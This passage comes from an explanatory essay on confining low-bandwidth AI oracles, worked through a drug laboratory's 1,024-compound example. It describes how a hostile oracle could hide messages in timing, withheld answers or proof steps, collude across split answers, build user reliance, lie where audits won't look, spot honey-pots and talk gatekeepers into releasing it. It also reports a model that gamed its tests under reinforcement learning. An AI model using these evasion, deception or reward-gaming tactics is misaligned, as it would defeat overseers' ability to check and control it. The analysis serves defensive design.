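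The list also does half the work of stating the question, and the reward does the rest. Suppose that the list contains the 1,024 compounds and that the laboratory runs an overnight test of all of them on cells. If the compound that the oracle names comes in at rank r, Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives

R = (1,024 − r) / 1,023.

Naming the top-ranked compound earns a reward of 1, the 100th earns about 0.90, and the worst earns 0. The episode lasts one night. If the reward depended on a full medical trial, the episode would last for years.

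The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

### How much an answer can carry

A choice among m permitted answers carries at most log₂(m) bits, so the capacity of a reply format is easy to work out.

| Permitted reply | Number of choices | Capacity |
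|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | About 1.6 bits |
| A probability to three digits | 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| One of the compounds | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The best three compounds, in order | About 1.07 billion | About 30 bits |
| All 1,024 compounds, in order | 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1 | About 8,770 bits |

Small changes to the format can therefore greatly increase how much information an answer can carry. If a director asks for a complete ranking instead of a single name, the reply can carry almost 900 times as much.

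These figures hold only if the oracle can vary nothing except its choice. If it also controls when it replies, and the operators can tell 60 different delays apart, the timing can carry up to 5.9 more bits. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post about confined AI, suggests that the software release every answer after the same wait and treat a late answer as no answer.

The option to reply "undetermined" is harder to deal with. Even if software could confirm every "yes" and "no", so that the oracle could never give a false one, the oracle could still claim not to know. Operators can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling to answer a question unless they know how hard the question is. Over 20 questions, it could choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answering and withholding. By withholding some answers, it could push the operators towards other questions, and so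 towards a plan they would not otherwise have followed.

The post describes this as a potentially fatal problem and offers two partial remedies. Operators could stop using a system that they suspect of withholding answers, or run several systems on problems of varying difficulty to expose one that does. They could also decide in advance which question will follow each possible reply, including silence, so that the oracle chooses only among paths that people have already examined. But if the operators can't write a useful plan of this kind, they lose most of the oracle's value by taking this precaution.

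### Is there a harmful answer on the list?

An invented example shows why short lists seem safe. Suppose that one message in a million would be harmful and that the operators' list is a random sample of all messages, drawn independently of the oracle. About one in a thousand lists of 1,024 answers (10 bits) would then contain a harmful answer. A list of 1,048,576 answers (20 bits) would contain about one harmful answer on average, and each further bit would double that average.

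Even one harmful answer on the list is dangerous, because a capable oracle looking for one will find it. Useful questions can easily require a list long enough to be dangerous. Armstrong's example in *Contest* is a choice among a million AI safety projects, which takes about 20 bits.

Nobody can check the assumed rate of one in a million. Whether a message does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so testers could read a harmful message and not recognise it. There is also no general test for harmful messages, just as there is none for harmful programs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that no algorithm can always tell harmful messages from harmless ones for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly. They add that this is not a theorem about persuading real people.

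The theorem covers messages of unlimited length, so it does not apply to a short list of answers. A perfect filter for 1,024 answers exists in principle, because a table could mark each one "harmful" or "harmless". But Amer and colleagues show that, for rules that no algorithm can decide, no general procedure produces the correct table for every length limit, so the laboratory would have to fill in its table by judgement.

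The assumption of independence fails for a different reason. Chemists chose the 1,024 compounds because they expect them to have strong effects on the body, so harmful entries are probably much more common on the list than in a random sample. The oracle may also have influenced the list, for example by recommending a family of molecules last year that the chemists used as the basis for this year's candidates.

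Even a correct average would say little about an oracle that selects its answers for their effects. Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the expected loss from one use of a filtered system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ.

Here α is the probability that an adversary is making the choice, σ is the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden message past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such a message would cause. If the oracle is the adversary, α is 1 for every question. The formula does not include the filter's average error on ordinary messages.

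### Few bits, large consequences

Capacity measures how many different messages an answer could carry, which may have little to do with how much depends on the answer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) develops this point from a puzzle that the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973. A program processes a customer's confidential records and sends a bill to the program's owner. It could hide some of that data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer can't prevent this, Lampson advises reducing the number of bits the bill can carry.

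That works well against an ordinary program, which has no reason to leak one fact rather than another. A program that reasons about consequences could use its single bit for the most damaging fact in the records, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity also limits harm only under at least one of three conditions:

- The sender does not choose strategically.
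- The sender and receiver do not share enough background to settle which fact the signal is about.
- The remaining capacity is too small to convey even the most harmful fact.

An oracle's operators will struggle to meet any of these conditions. They assume that the oracle is hostile, and their question makes clear to everyone what the answer refers to. They also deliberately ask about important matters, so even a one-bit answer can do serious harm, for example when the director asks whether to begin trials on patients.

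### When the answer decides the outcome

Rewarding accuracy can restrict an oracle's choice further, but only for some questions. In the overnight cell test, naming a compound does not change how the cells respond, so an oracle that maximizes its reward has to name the compound it predicts will perform best. This leaves it almost no choice. When the best answer to a question stays the best after publication, as it does here, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

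Suppose the director asks instead which compound the laboratory will test next year, and the laboratory always tests whichever compound the oracle names. Any of the 1,024 possible answers will then be correct if the oracle gives it. A reward for accuracy is the same for every answer, so the oracle can use all 10 bits for any purpose. A more realistic question, such as which compound will attract the most investment, raises a similar problem.

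A short list still helps with such questions, because the oracle can bring about only the outcomes on the list. A yes-or-no question has two, and the operators can consider beforehand whether both would be acceptable. They can't do this for every text that an unrestricted oracle might write.

### Answers that add up

Limiting the length of each answer does not limit the total information the system can send over many answers. A laboratory that asks for one compound number every working day receives about 2,500 bits in a year, enough for about 50 words of ordinary text.

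Armstrong and O'Rourke show how the problem can arise with only two answers. Suppose operators trust no message longer than 5 bits but want to know which of 1,024 compounds is best. They could arrange the compounds in a 32-by-32 grid and ask one oracle for the row and another for the column. Each reply carries 5 bits and is safe by itself, but together the two replies can express any of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has established that all of those are safe. If one combination would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half.

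Their remedy is to confirm each part before asking for the next. The operators confirm the row, reward the first oracle and shut it down, and only then ask for the column. If the first oracle cares only about its own episode, it has nothing to gain from what happens afterwards.

The remedy requires questions whose parts people can check separately, and the original question has no such parts. To confirm that row 20 contains the best compound, the laboratory would have to test every compound in all 32 rows. It could instead ask which row has the best average in the cell test and check the answer overnight, but that row may not contain the best compound.

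Information is not the only thing that builds up. People also come to rely on an adviser that is usually right. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The oracle earns approval from the person, who rates it more highly as reliance grows. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which in this model does not build reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does.

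In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message costs the oracle 0.1 units of approval. It closes 1% of the remaining distance to full reliance, and reliance does not fade. Approval in each later round counts for 95% as much as in the round before. Starting from no reliance, one such message therefore adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains are worth

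0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost. In a session of 16 rounds they are worth about 0.102, so building reliance pays. With no limit on the session, the formulas imply that the best strategy is to send 64 such messages in a row, after which about 47% of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

A check on individual answers would miss a gradual growth in reliance on the system's advice. Oberman considers a rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current value of ε, the share of behaviour that advice can move. Every message passes by definition, while ε keeps rising. A message can build reliance even by recommending what the person was going to do anyway. A yes-or-no oracle can do this too, by agreeing with what the director already believes.

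Oberman compares two safeguards that act from outside the conversation. A fixed ceiling on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on. In the laboratory, a rule might let the oracle's advice decide only a certain share of the trials. But the general guarantee is meaningful only if the ceiling is low, below 5% in the example above. Short sessions with a reset remove the oracle's reason to encourage reliance, but they don't limit how much reliance can build up within a session. Neither safeguard undoes the effects of earlier advice, such as the laboratory's decision to shelve 1,023 compounds.

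In this model, a reset returns the person's reliance to a starting level. Restoring the oracle's saved state does not do that, because the director still remembers the last 50 good answers. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as a careful director would. Its exact thresholds matter less than the finding that the same oracle, with the same reward, can be safe in short sessions and manipulative in long ones.

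### Can a yes-or-no oracle steer events?

The most extreme low-bandwidth oracle can say only "yes" or "no". There is nevertheless an argument that such a system could get people to do almost anything:

1. The oracle has a goal that extends beyond the current question, and some series of human actions would achieve it.
2. Instructions for those actions fit into a finite string of bits.
3. Yes-or-no answers can spell out any such string, one bit at a time.
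4. The oracle can earn people's trust by answering correctly for long enough.
5. People will then ask questions whose answers can carry the string, and will act on the result without seeing where it leads.

If all five premises are true, the oracle can eventually bring about the actions it wants.

The premises about strings are true, but they leave out the time needed to send one. A 1,000-character instruction takes about 8,000 bits in ordinary text encoding. At one bit per answer and 20 questions a day, the oracle would need about 400 days to deliver it.

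The last premise is more plausible than it looks. Nobody would ask "is the first bit 1?" thousands of times, but people who want a long answer from a yes-or-no oracle have a good reason to do something similar. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes how to extract a complete design by asking whether a solution exists that begins with a given string, then extending the string piece by piece. The post requires proof of every answer. Without proof, the oracle could spell out a different design from the one people wanted. The oracle also may not need to spell anything out, because it can influence choices that people already face. For example, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one compound out of 1,024.

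Short episodes are meant to keep the oracle's goal from extending beyond the current question. An oracle that cares only about its present reward has no reason to earn trust for later use or to deliver part of a longer message. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. When training optimised each step separately, with an overseer judging how useful each step would be for later ones, the model did not learn this trick, and its programs did better on independent tests.

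Farquhar and colleagues say that the method removes the incentive for such plans but does not guarantee their absence, and that it does not address manipulation within a single answer. They also found that multi-step plans can return if the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes. A low-bandwidth oracle's reward often depends on them. If the laboratory asks a second question while the trial of compound 613 is still running, the second answer could affect the trial and so the reward for the first. To rule this out, operators would have to ask nothing else until the trial ended. They could instead give the reward early, based on an estimate, but the oracle would then gain from anything that made the estimate more favorable.

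Training may also fail to produce an oracle with such a short horizon. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave simple learners two numbers to predict. A deliberately high prediction of one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners that ordinary training adjusted after each round did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer process that periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the learners often began to exploit it, although the measure of success had not changed. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment solved the problem in this test but worked poorly in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the general point that the episode designers have in mind may differ from the period over which training actually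 pushes a model to optimise.

Short episodes prevent an oracle from carrying out a plan over many answers only if training produces an oracle with no interest in later episodes. Even then, a single answer can do harm if the question is important enough. A yes-or-no format is therefore not safe by itself. It can still help, because if an oracle needs hundreds of answers to carry out a plan, its operators have that many chances to stop asking.

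### What short answers leave out

The most obvious loss is the explanation. The oracle can name compound 613, but it can't say that the compound blocks a particular enzyme or that it might be dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The director has to trust the answer or test the compound, and chemists learn nothing that would help them design the next one.

*Contest* notes that operators also can't have long discussions with such an oracle to settle what their terms mean. If the director asks for the "best" compound, the oracle can't ask whether a slightly weaker drug with fewer side effects would be better. The reward has to cover such matters in advance, and an oversight in it leads to a wrong answer that looks like any other.

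A restricted answer can still be useful if it tells experts where to look, rather than giving them a conclusion to take on trust. In one entry in the contest, the oracle names a location in a computer program and a type of error. Experts then search that location, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a fault they find. The experts can see the fault for themselves, so they need no explanation. But identifying one line in a million and one of four types of error already takes a 22-bit answer.

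The greatest loss is open-ended help, because the list can contain only what people have already thought of. A superintelligent oracle might be able to identify a much better medicine that is not among the 1,024 compounds, but it could not name it. If none of the compounds works, the oracle can report this only if the operators included "none of these" as an option.

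## Checking answers by sampling, comparison and proof

An oracle restricted to a short list of answers can still choose a false one. Operators therefore need to find out whether an answer is true, preferably before they act on it. Checking every answer in full would mean doing all the work again, so they need methods that take less work than the oracle saves.

### Random audits

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough effort, then thoroughly checking a random selection of the answers. If operators ask a million such questions and check a thousand answers, they can estimate how often the oracle is wrong and use the other 999,000 answers without working them out themselves.

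If a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An oracle that gets 0.3% of its answers wrong has a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 1,000 random checks without an error. An oracle with a higher error rate would be even less likely to pass. So if 1,000 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. The total number of answers hardly matters, and the same 1,000 checks would be enough for a billion answers. In general, n checks without an error put the limit at roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.03% takes 10,000 checks.

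An error rate of 0.3% still allows about 3,000 wrong answers in a million. Operators might accept that many honest mistakes if they were scattered at random. But an oracle with a hidden aim can choose where to lie, and one lie may be enough to achieve that aim.

| False answers among a million | Chance that 1,000 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
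| 3,000 | 95% |

The operators would have to check half a million answers to have an even chance of catching a single planted falsehood. They can improve the odds by always checking answers that would commit a lot of money or put people at risk. The oracle would then have to put a lie in an answer that looks unimportant, but a very capable oracle may know better than its operators which of those answers matter.

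The threat of an audit might also deter lying. Suppose a successful lie gains the oracle G, exposure costs it L, and the chance of a check is q. Lying doesn't pay if

q × L > (1 − q) × G.

If q is 1 in 1,000, the penalty must be more than 999 times the gain. In the escape model, release is worth more than any ordinary reward, so operators may have no penalty that large. The check also has to finish before the lie takes effect, because an audit next month can't deter an oracle whose false answer gets it released this week.

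### Why the oracle must not recognise a test

Operators should choose which answers to check only after the oracle has given them, using a draw that it cannot predict. The oracle then cannot know, when it answers, which answers will be checked. Mixing in test questions with known answers would take less work, but such questions tend to stand out. They may resemble textbook exercises or concern a problem whose solution was published years ago. An oracle that recognised them could answer them truthfully and lie elsewhere, so operators would learn nothing about its other answers even from a thousand correct test answers.

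The oracle may still be able to guess which answers nobody will ever check. Some would take a chemist a month to confirm, and others would take a research institute 50 years. Operators can audit only the answers that are practical to check, and a clean record on those is good evidence about the rest only if the oracle can't tell the two kinds apart or has no reason to treat them differently.

Memory resets make an audit more informative. If operators restore the same saved state before each question, the system that answers today is the one that passed last month's checks, and it has had no chance to learn the auditors' habits. Operators have to restart the audit after any further training.

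### Asking several oracles

Operators can also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other. A lie goes unnoticed only if they all tell the same one. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so the truth is a natural point of agreement. If two oracles each named one of 1,023 wrong compounds at random, they would match about one time in a thousand, and three would all match about one time in a million.

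Oracles that have no contact can still converge on the same false answer, because they don't lie at random. They might each choose the answer that the reader hopes for. If the director has spent ten years on one family of molecules, each oracle can work out that naming a member of that family will please the director. The experiments with o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model do what it believes its grader wants, and systems trained in similar ways may share the tendency. Honest oracles can also agree on an error because they learned it from the same medical literature.

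Copies of one model are the least useful for comparison, because they tend to reason alike. The oracles in the 2012 proposal should therefore differ, ideally in motives that the others don't know. Restricting what the oracles learn is more useful here than elsewhere, because an oracle that knows little about the others will find it harder to predict their lies.

Rewarding the oracles for agreement would be a mistake, because each would then gain by predicting the others' answers instead of the correct one. If operators discard disputed answers, any single oracle can veto an answer by disagreeing. It could then use a series of vetoes to steer the operators towards other questions, as it could with the reply "undetermined".

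Suppose the operators question n oracles and accept an answer when at least k oracles give it, where k is more than half of n. It takes k liars to get a falsehood accepted and n − k + 1 liars to block the truth. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes one kind of sabotage harder makes the other easier. If there are five oracles and all of them must agree, it takes five liars to get a falsehood accepted but only one to block the truth. If a majority is enough, it takes three liars to do either.

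It is better to treat a dispute as a reason to investigate. If the question has only one right answer, at least one of the oracles is wrong, and a check can show which. Comparison helps most against a single planted falsehood, which a random audit would probably miss but one honest and competent oracle would expose by contradicting it. An oracle could still dispute true answers to exhaust the people who check them, but each completed check would count against it.

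### Honey-pots

A honey-pot is something tempting that operators leave within the system's reach but forbid it to take. It might be extra computing power, or a file that appears to contain the answer to the current question. If the system takes it, the operators learn, with little harm done, that the system will disobey them.

Refusing the bait is harder to interpret. Suppose the operators initially think there is a 50% chance that the system would break the rules if it believed nobody was watching. Suppose also that a well-behaved system always refuses the bait, while a badly behaved one takes it unless it recognises the trap. If a badly behaved system would recognise the trap 10% of the time, a refusal lowers the probability of bad behaviour to

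0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If it would recognise the trap 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 49.7%, so the operators have learned almost nothing. They also have no good way to estimate how often a system cleverer than they are would recognise a trap. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore considers honey-pots important in early development but "nearly completely useless" for a superintelligence. A random audit is more effective because it needs no disguise. The oracle can know exactly how the audit works without knowing which answers the operators will check.

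### What a proof checker guarantees

Operators can check any mathematical answer if the oracle supplies a formal proof. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed mathematical software as a practical starting point for research on safe oracles. They described computer algebra systems, which solve equations and manipulate formulas, as primitive oracles for a single subject. They wanted to integrate these with theorem provers, which require proofs to proceed strictly from formal axioms so that software can verify each step. Writing such proofs was so laborious that people used theorem provers mainly for critical software and hardware. An oracle could write the proofs, and a much simpler program could check them.

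If a proof checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whatever the oracle's reasons for proving it. If one of a million claimed theorems were false, a random audit of 1,000 would miss it 99.9% of the time. The checker would reject every attempt to prove it, as long as the axioms are consistent and the checker works correctly.

A flaw in the checker could undo this guarantee, because the checker has to process whatever the oracle writes. Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system might exploit defects in its mathematical components to manipulate the user. To reduce this risk, designers can keep the trusted part of the checker very small, and operators can run the same proof through several checkers written by different teams.

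AI systems now produce important results with such proofs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for writing formal mathematics, so mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

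People still have to work out what the theorem means. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponential time. If n is 1,024, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ of them, which is still far too many for any computer, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two widely used lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but that the algorithm appears impractical even on a large one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, found in its initial assessment that the result does not break the US encryption standards based on lattices. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic itself saw no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Lean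 did not check any of these human judgements about the theorem.

### What a valid proof can still hide

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses what people wanted to know. Suppose the director asks for proof that a dosing schedule never lets the amount of a drug in the blood exceed a safe level. The formal statement has to include an assumption about how quickly the body removes the drug. If the assumed rate is for healthy kidneys, the proof can be valid and the schedule can still poison a patient with kidney disease.

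An oracle that wrote the statement could deliberately include a convenient assumption of this kind. People should therefore write the statement themselves, or at least study it closely before they rely on the proof. This is often feasible because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

An oracle could put a message in a valid proof by adding unnecessary steps or by choosing between equally good routes, and a checker would still accept the proof. If a proof has 100 places where either of two routes would work, those choices alone can carry 100 bits. Software can delete steps that the conclusion does not use, but removing the information in the choice of routes is much harder. Comparing proofs from two oracles doesn't help much either, because two honest oracles will often find different proofs.

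The safest remedy is for nobody to read the proof. The operators write the statement, the oracle submits a proof, and the checking software displays either "proved" or nothing, then deletes the proof. The operators receive at most one bit, however long the proof is, and the oracle cannot get a false statement marked "proved" unless the checker has a flaw. The oracle can still influence people by choosing which true statements to leave unproved. The operators also lose the ideas in the proof, which mathematicians often value more than the result.

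### The limits of automated filters

Most useful answers are not theorems, so operators might want a program that reads each question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Meta, Microsoft and others already supply such filters for language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that such filters cannot work reliably for every model.

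Their main theorem is that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem requires the filter to let most innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. Ball and colleagues think a realistic filter has to use less compute than the model. If it were equally powerful, developers would have to make the filter safe too, and could use it in place of the model.

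Another of their theorems concerns answers, which matter more than questions when an oracle's operators write all the questions. For every language model there is a second model, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what would happen in the world if somebody used it, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

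Filters that reword a prompt instead of blocking it have a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters fail against some models if there are watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a text) that survive the rewording.

The theorems prove that such models exist, but Ball and colleagues admit that the ones they construct behave in contrived ways. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In programs on the Ethereum network, a flaw that had seemed only theoretical let an attacker steal more than $60 million in 2016. This argument is stronger for oracles, because research on confinement already assumes that the system may be hostile and may find any weakness that exists.

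The theorems matter less for some oracles than for others. The theorem about prompts holds only if innocent prompts vary widely, because there must be many innocent prompts that a harmful one could resemble. An oracle that only chooses among 1,024 compound numbers allows very little of this variety, and people can judge every possible answer in advance. An oracle that writes long reports allows far more variety.

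The theorem about answers is a better model of hidden flaws than of persuasion. A paragraph that persuades the director to release the oracle has to affect a human reader, so a filter that could simulate that reader closely enough would detect that effect. A drug design with a delayed side effect can do harm without affecting its reader.

Ball and colleagues also apply their argument to an early version of Scientist AI, in which one predictor would propose experiments and a more powerful one would judge whether they were safe. They argue that the judge could miss dangerous proposals, and that if the first predictor were trustworthy by design, it would not need a judge. But a trustworthy predictor can still make mistakes, and a second one with more computing power could catch some of them.

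### Does the assumption behind the theorems survive?

The main theorem and the one about answers both assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time that even running many machines at once can't greatly shorten. Ball and colleagues use a version based on RSA, a common encryption system that relies on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone who could find those factors quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly, and that version of the proof would fail.

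In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on old 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. This does not threaten the theorem, because the puzzles can use larger numbers. Only a method that stayed fast as the numbers grew could threaten it.

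A later disclosure is harder to assess. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public.

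The US National Security Agency did not describe any algorithm as broken in its guidance that week, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded, as Matishak and Martin reported. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The RSA assumption therefore deserves less confidence than it did in 2025, although no published result refutes it.

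A large quantum computer would defeat the RSA version. Ball and colleagues note that researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors, a lattice problem they hoped would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's November algorithm attacks structured forms of that problem. It weakens the case for puzzles that depend on those forms, but it needs a quantum computer and is impractical so far. It also does not show that time-lock puzzles are impossible in general, so it does not refute the assumption itself.

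If the model cooperates with the person who writes the prompts, Ball and colleagues can replace time-lock puzzles with weaker assumptions and rule out a wider class of filters. If the model and the prompt writer share a secret that the filter lacks, the result for a single harmful prompt needs no unproven assumption, so an advance in code-breaking could not overturn it.

Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the filter paper, welcomes attacks on cryptographic assumptions and argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. If every known time-lock puzzle failed, operators would lose a proof that reliable filters are impossible, but that would not give them a reliable filter.

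### Which checks suit the 1,024 compounds

None of these methods can confirm before a trial that compound 613 will cure patients, but the laboratory can check narrower predictions that influence the choice of compound. Suppose the oracle predicts which of the 1,024 compounds damage liver tissue, and that testing one compound takes a week, so the laboratory can run 50 tests a year. The laboratory picks the 50 compounds at random after the oracle has answered.

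To get the director to choose 613, the oracle might falsely report that 20 promising rivals are toxic. The laboratory would have about a 64% chance of testing at least one of them. If there is only one serious rival to eliminate, the chance falls to about 5%.

The director can do better by concentrating tests on predictions that would change the decision. If the overnight cell test has identified 100 strong candidates, the laboratory could use 25 of its 50 tests on a random selection of them. It would have a 25% chance of catching a single false report among the 100, and would almost certainly catch at least one if there were 20. The other 25 tests would go to the rest of the list.

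The laboratory may also have old results that it never published. It can include those compounds in the list as unmarked test questions and compare the oracle's predictions with its own records at no extra cost. The answers cannot have been in the oracle's training data, but the oracle might still guess which compounds a laboratory of this kind would have tested already.

A second oracle from a different developer could predict liver damage for the same list. The laboratory would test the compounds the two disagree on, starting with the strongest candidates. If both oracles learned the same error from the literature and wrongly predict that a good compound is toxic, only testing compounds at random would reveal the mistake.

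Proof is less useful here, because no set of axioms describes the human body well enough to prove that a medicine works. But the oracle could prove that the software used to analyse the trial calculates what the statisticians specified. A content filter would add almost nothing, since the text "613" would be the same whether or not the oracle chose the compound honestly.

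## Human review and persuasion

After the tests, comparisons and proofs, a person still has to read the answer "613" and decide what to do with it. The reviewer must judge whether the answer is right and safe to use, and must also keep the confinement unchanged, even if a small exception seems sensible.

The two tasks need opposite habits. Someone judging compounds should listen to reasons and change her mind when they are strong. A guard should refuse every request for release, even if she can't rebut the argument for it. A person who does both jobs may have to consider an argument about an enzyme with an open mind and refuse one about connecting a network cable within the same hour. Success at the first task also makes the second harder, because every good answer is another reason to trust the machine.

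### Separating the readers from the keys

The laboratory could divide the work like this:

1. The director writes the question, and nobody adds to it once the oracle is running.
2. A chemist and a toxicologist from outside the project read the answer separately. Each writes down a verdict before hearing the other's.
3. Neither of them can write back. If they need to know more, the director puts a new question to a freshly reset oracle.
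4. The laboratory acts on the answer only when both verdicts and the relevant test results are on file. Nobody can waive a step alone, and that includes the director.
5. Nobody who reads the answers has the passwords or the authority to connect the machine. Those belong to a board that never sees the oracle's text.

The third step matters most if the oracle writes free text. In a long conversation with no set topic, it could move from discussing compounds to discussing its own situation, learn which arguments persuade this particular reader, and try again. If the reader cannot reply, the oracle gets one attempt and no feedback. The fourth step means that staff do not have to refute an argument for skipping the toxicologist once, even though the oracle or a tired colleague may have an excellent reason.

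Under the last step, a reviewer who has come to favour release must still persuade the board in her own words. This makes release harder, but a sincere colleague may be more convincing than any machine. Requiring several votes helps only if the board members have different weaknesses. If each of three members has a 20% chance of giving way, all three will do so 0.8% of the time if their chances are independent, but 20% of the time if any argument that persuades one persuades them all.

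### The gatekeeper role-plays

The best-known evidence about the second task is a game that Yudkowsky first played in 2002. People kept telling him they could not imagine anything a superhuman AI might say that would make them release it. So he offered to play the AI himself, over a private text channel for at least two hours, and to pay the other player $10 for keeping him in. Nathan Russell accepted in March, David McFadzean played for $20 in July, and both let him out.

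Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after the second game, but he says he followed the AI player's rules in both games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing for no reason. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine does not count, even though a real AI could use the machine to escape. The AI player also decides the result of every test. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and the AI player provides one, the gatekeeper cannot claim that it killed the patients.

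Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he then played three more games for much larger stakes, with people offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Including the earlier games, he secured three releases in five attempts, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites as a sign of how vulnerable gatekeepers are.

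Five games are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers give way, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". Even if the players had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and the players were far from random. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine giving in, while the later players were mostly curious. He won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $10 or $20, and one of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands. Higher stakes may make people more resistant, but the players differed in other ways too.

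The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent readers from studying one winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. But secrecy makes it impossible to rule out more mundane explanations of why gatekeepers lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game that ran well past two hours, between two players who lived together and had no money at stake. Commenters suggested that gatekeepers might give in because they want the public to take AI risk seriously, or because they know that nothing bad will happen. One commenter had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and wondered how many others had done the same. Another pointed out that prisoners almost never talk their way past guards, despite having strong reasons to try.

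The loser replied that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the real task would be, because it lasts an evening instead of a career and the opponent is human. Another player, Tuxedage, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but found the original rules lacking and wrote a new version.

If the reports are honest, the games show that firmly deciding to say no does not guarantee that a person will. They do not test the procedures above. Yudkowsky's rules give a single gatekeeper sole power over the release and forbid consulting friends. He listed variants with a committee, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to, and left them for others to try.

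### What large persuasion experiments found

Since 2025, researchers have measured AI persuasion in studies of thousands of people, though on political opinions rather than on releasing an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved them by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who were initially opposed.

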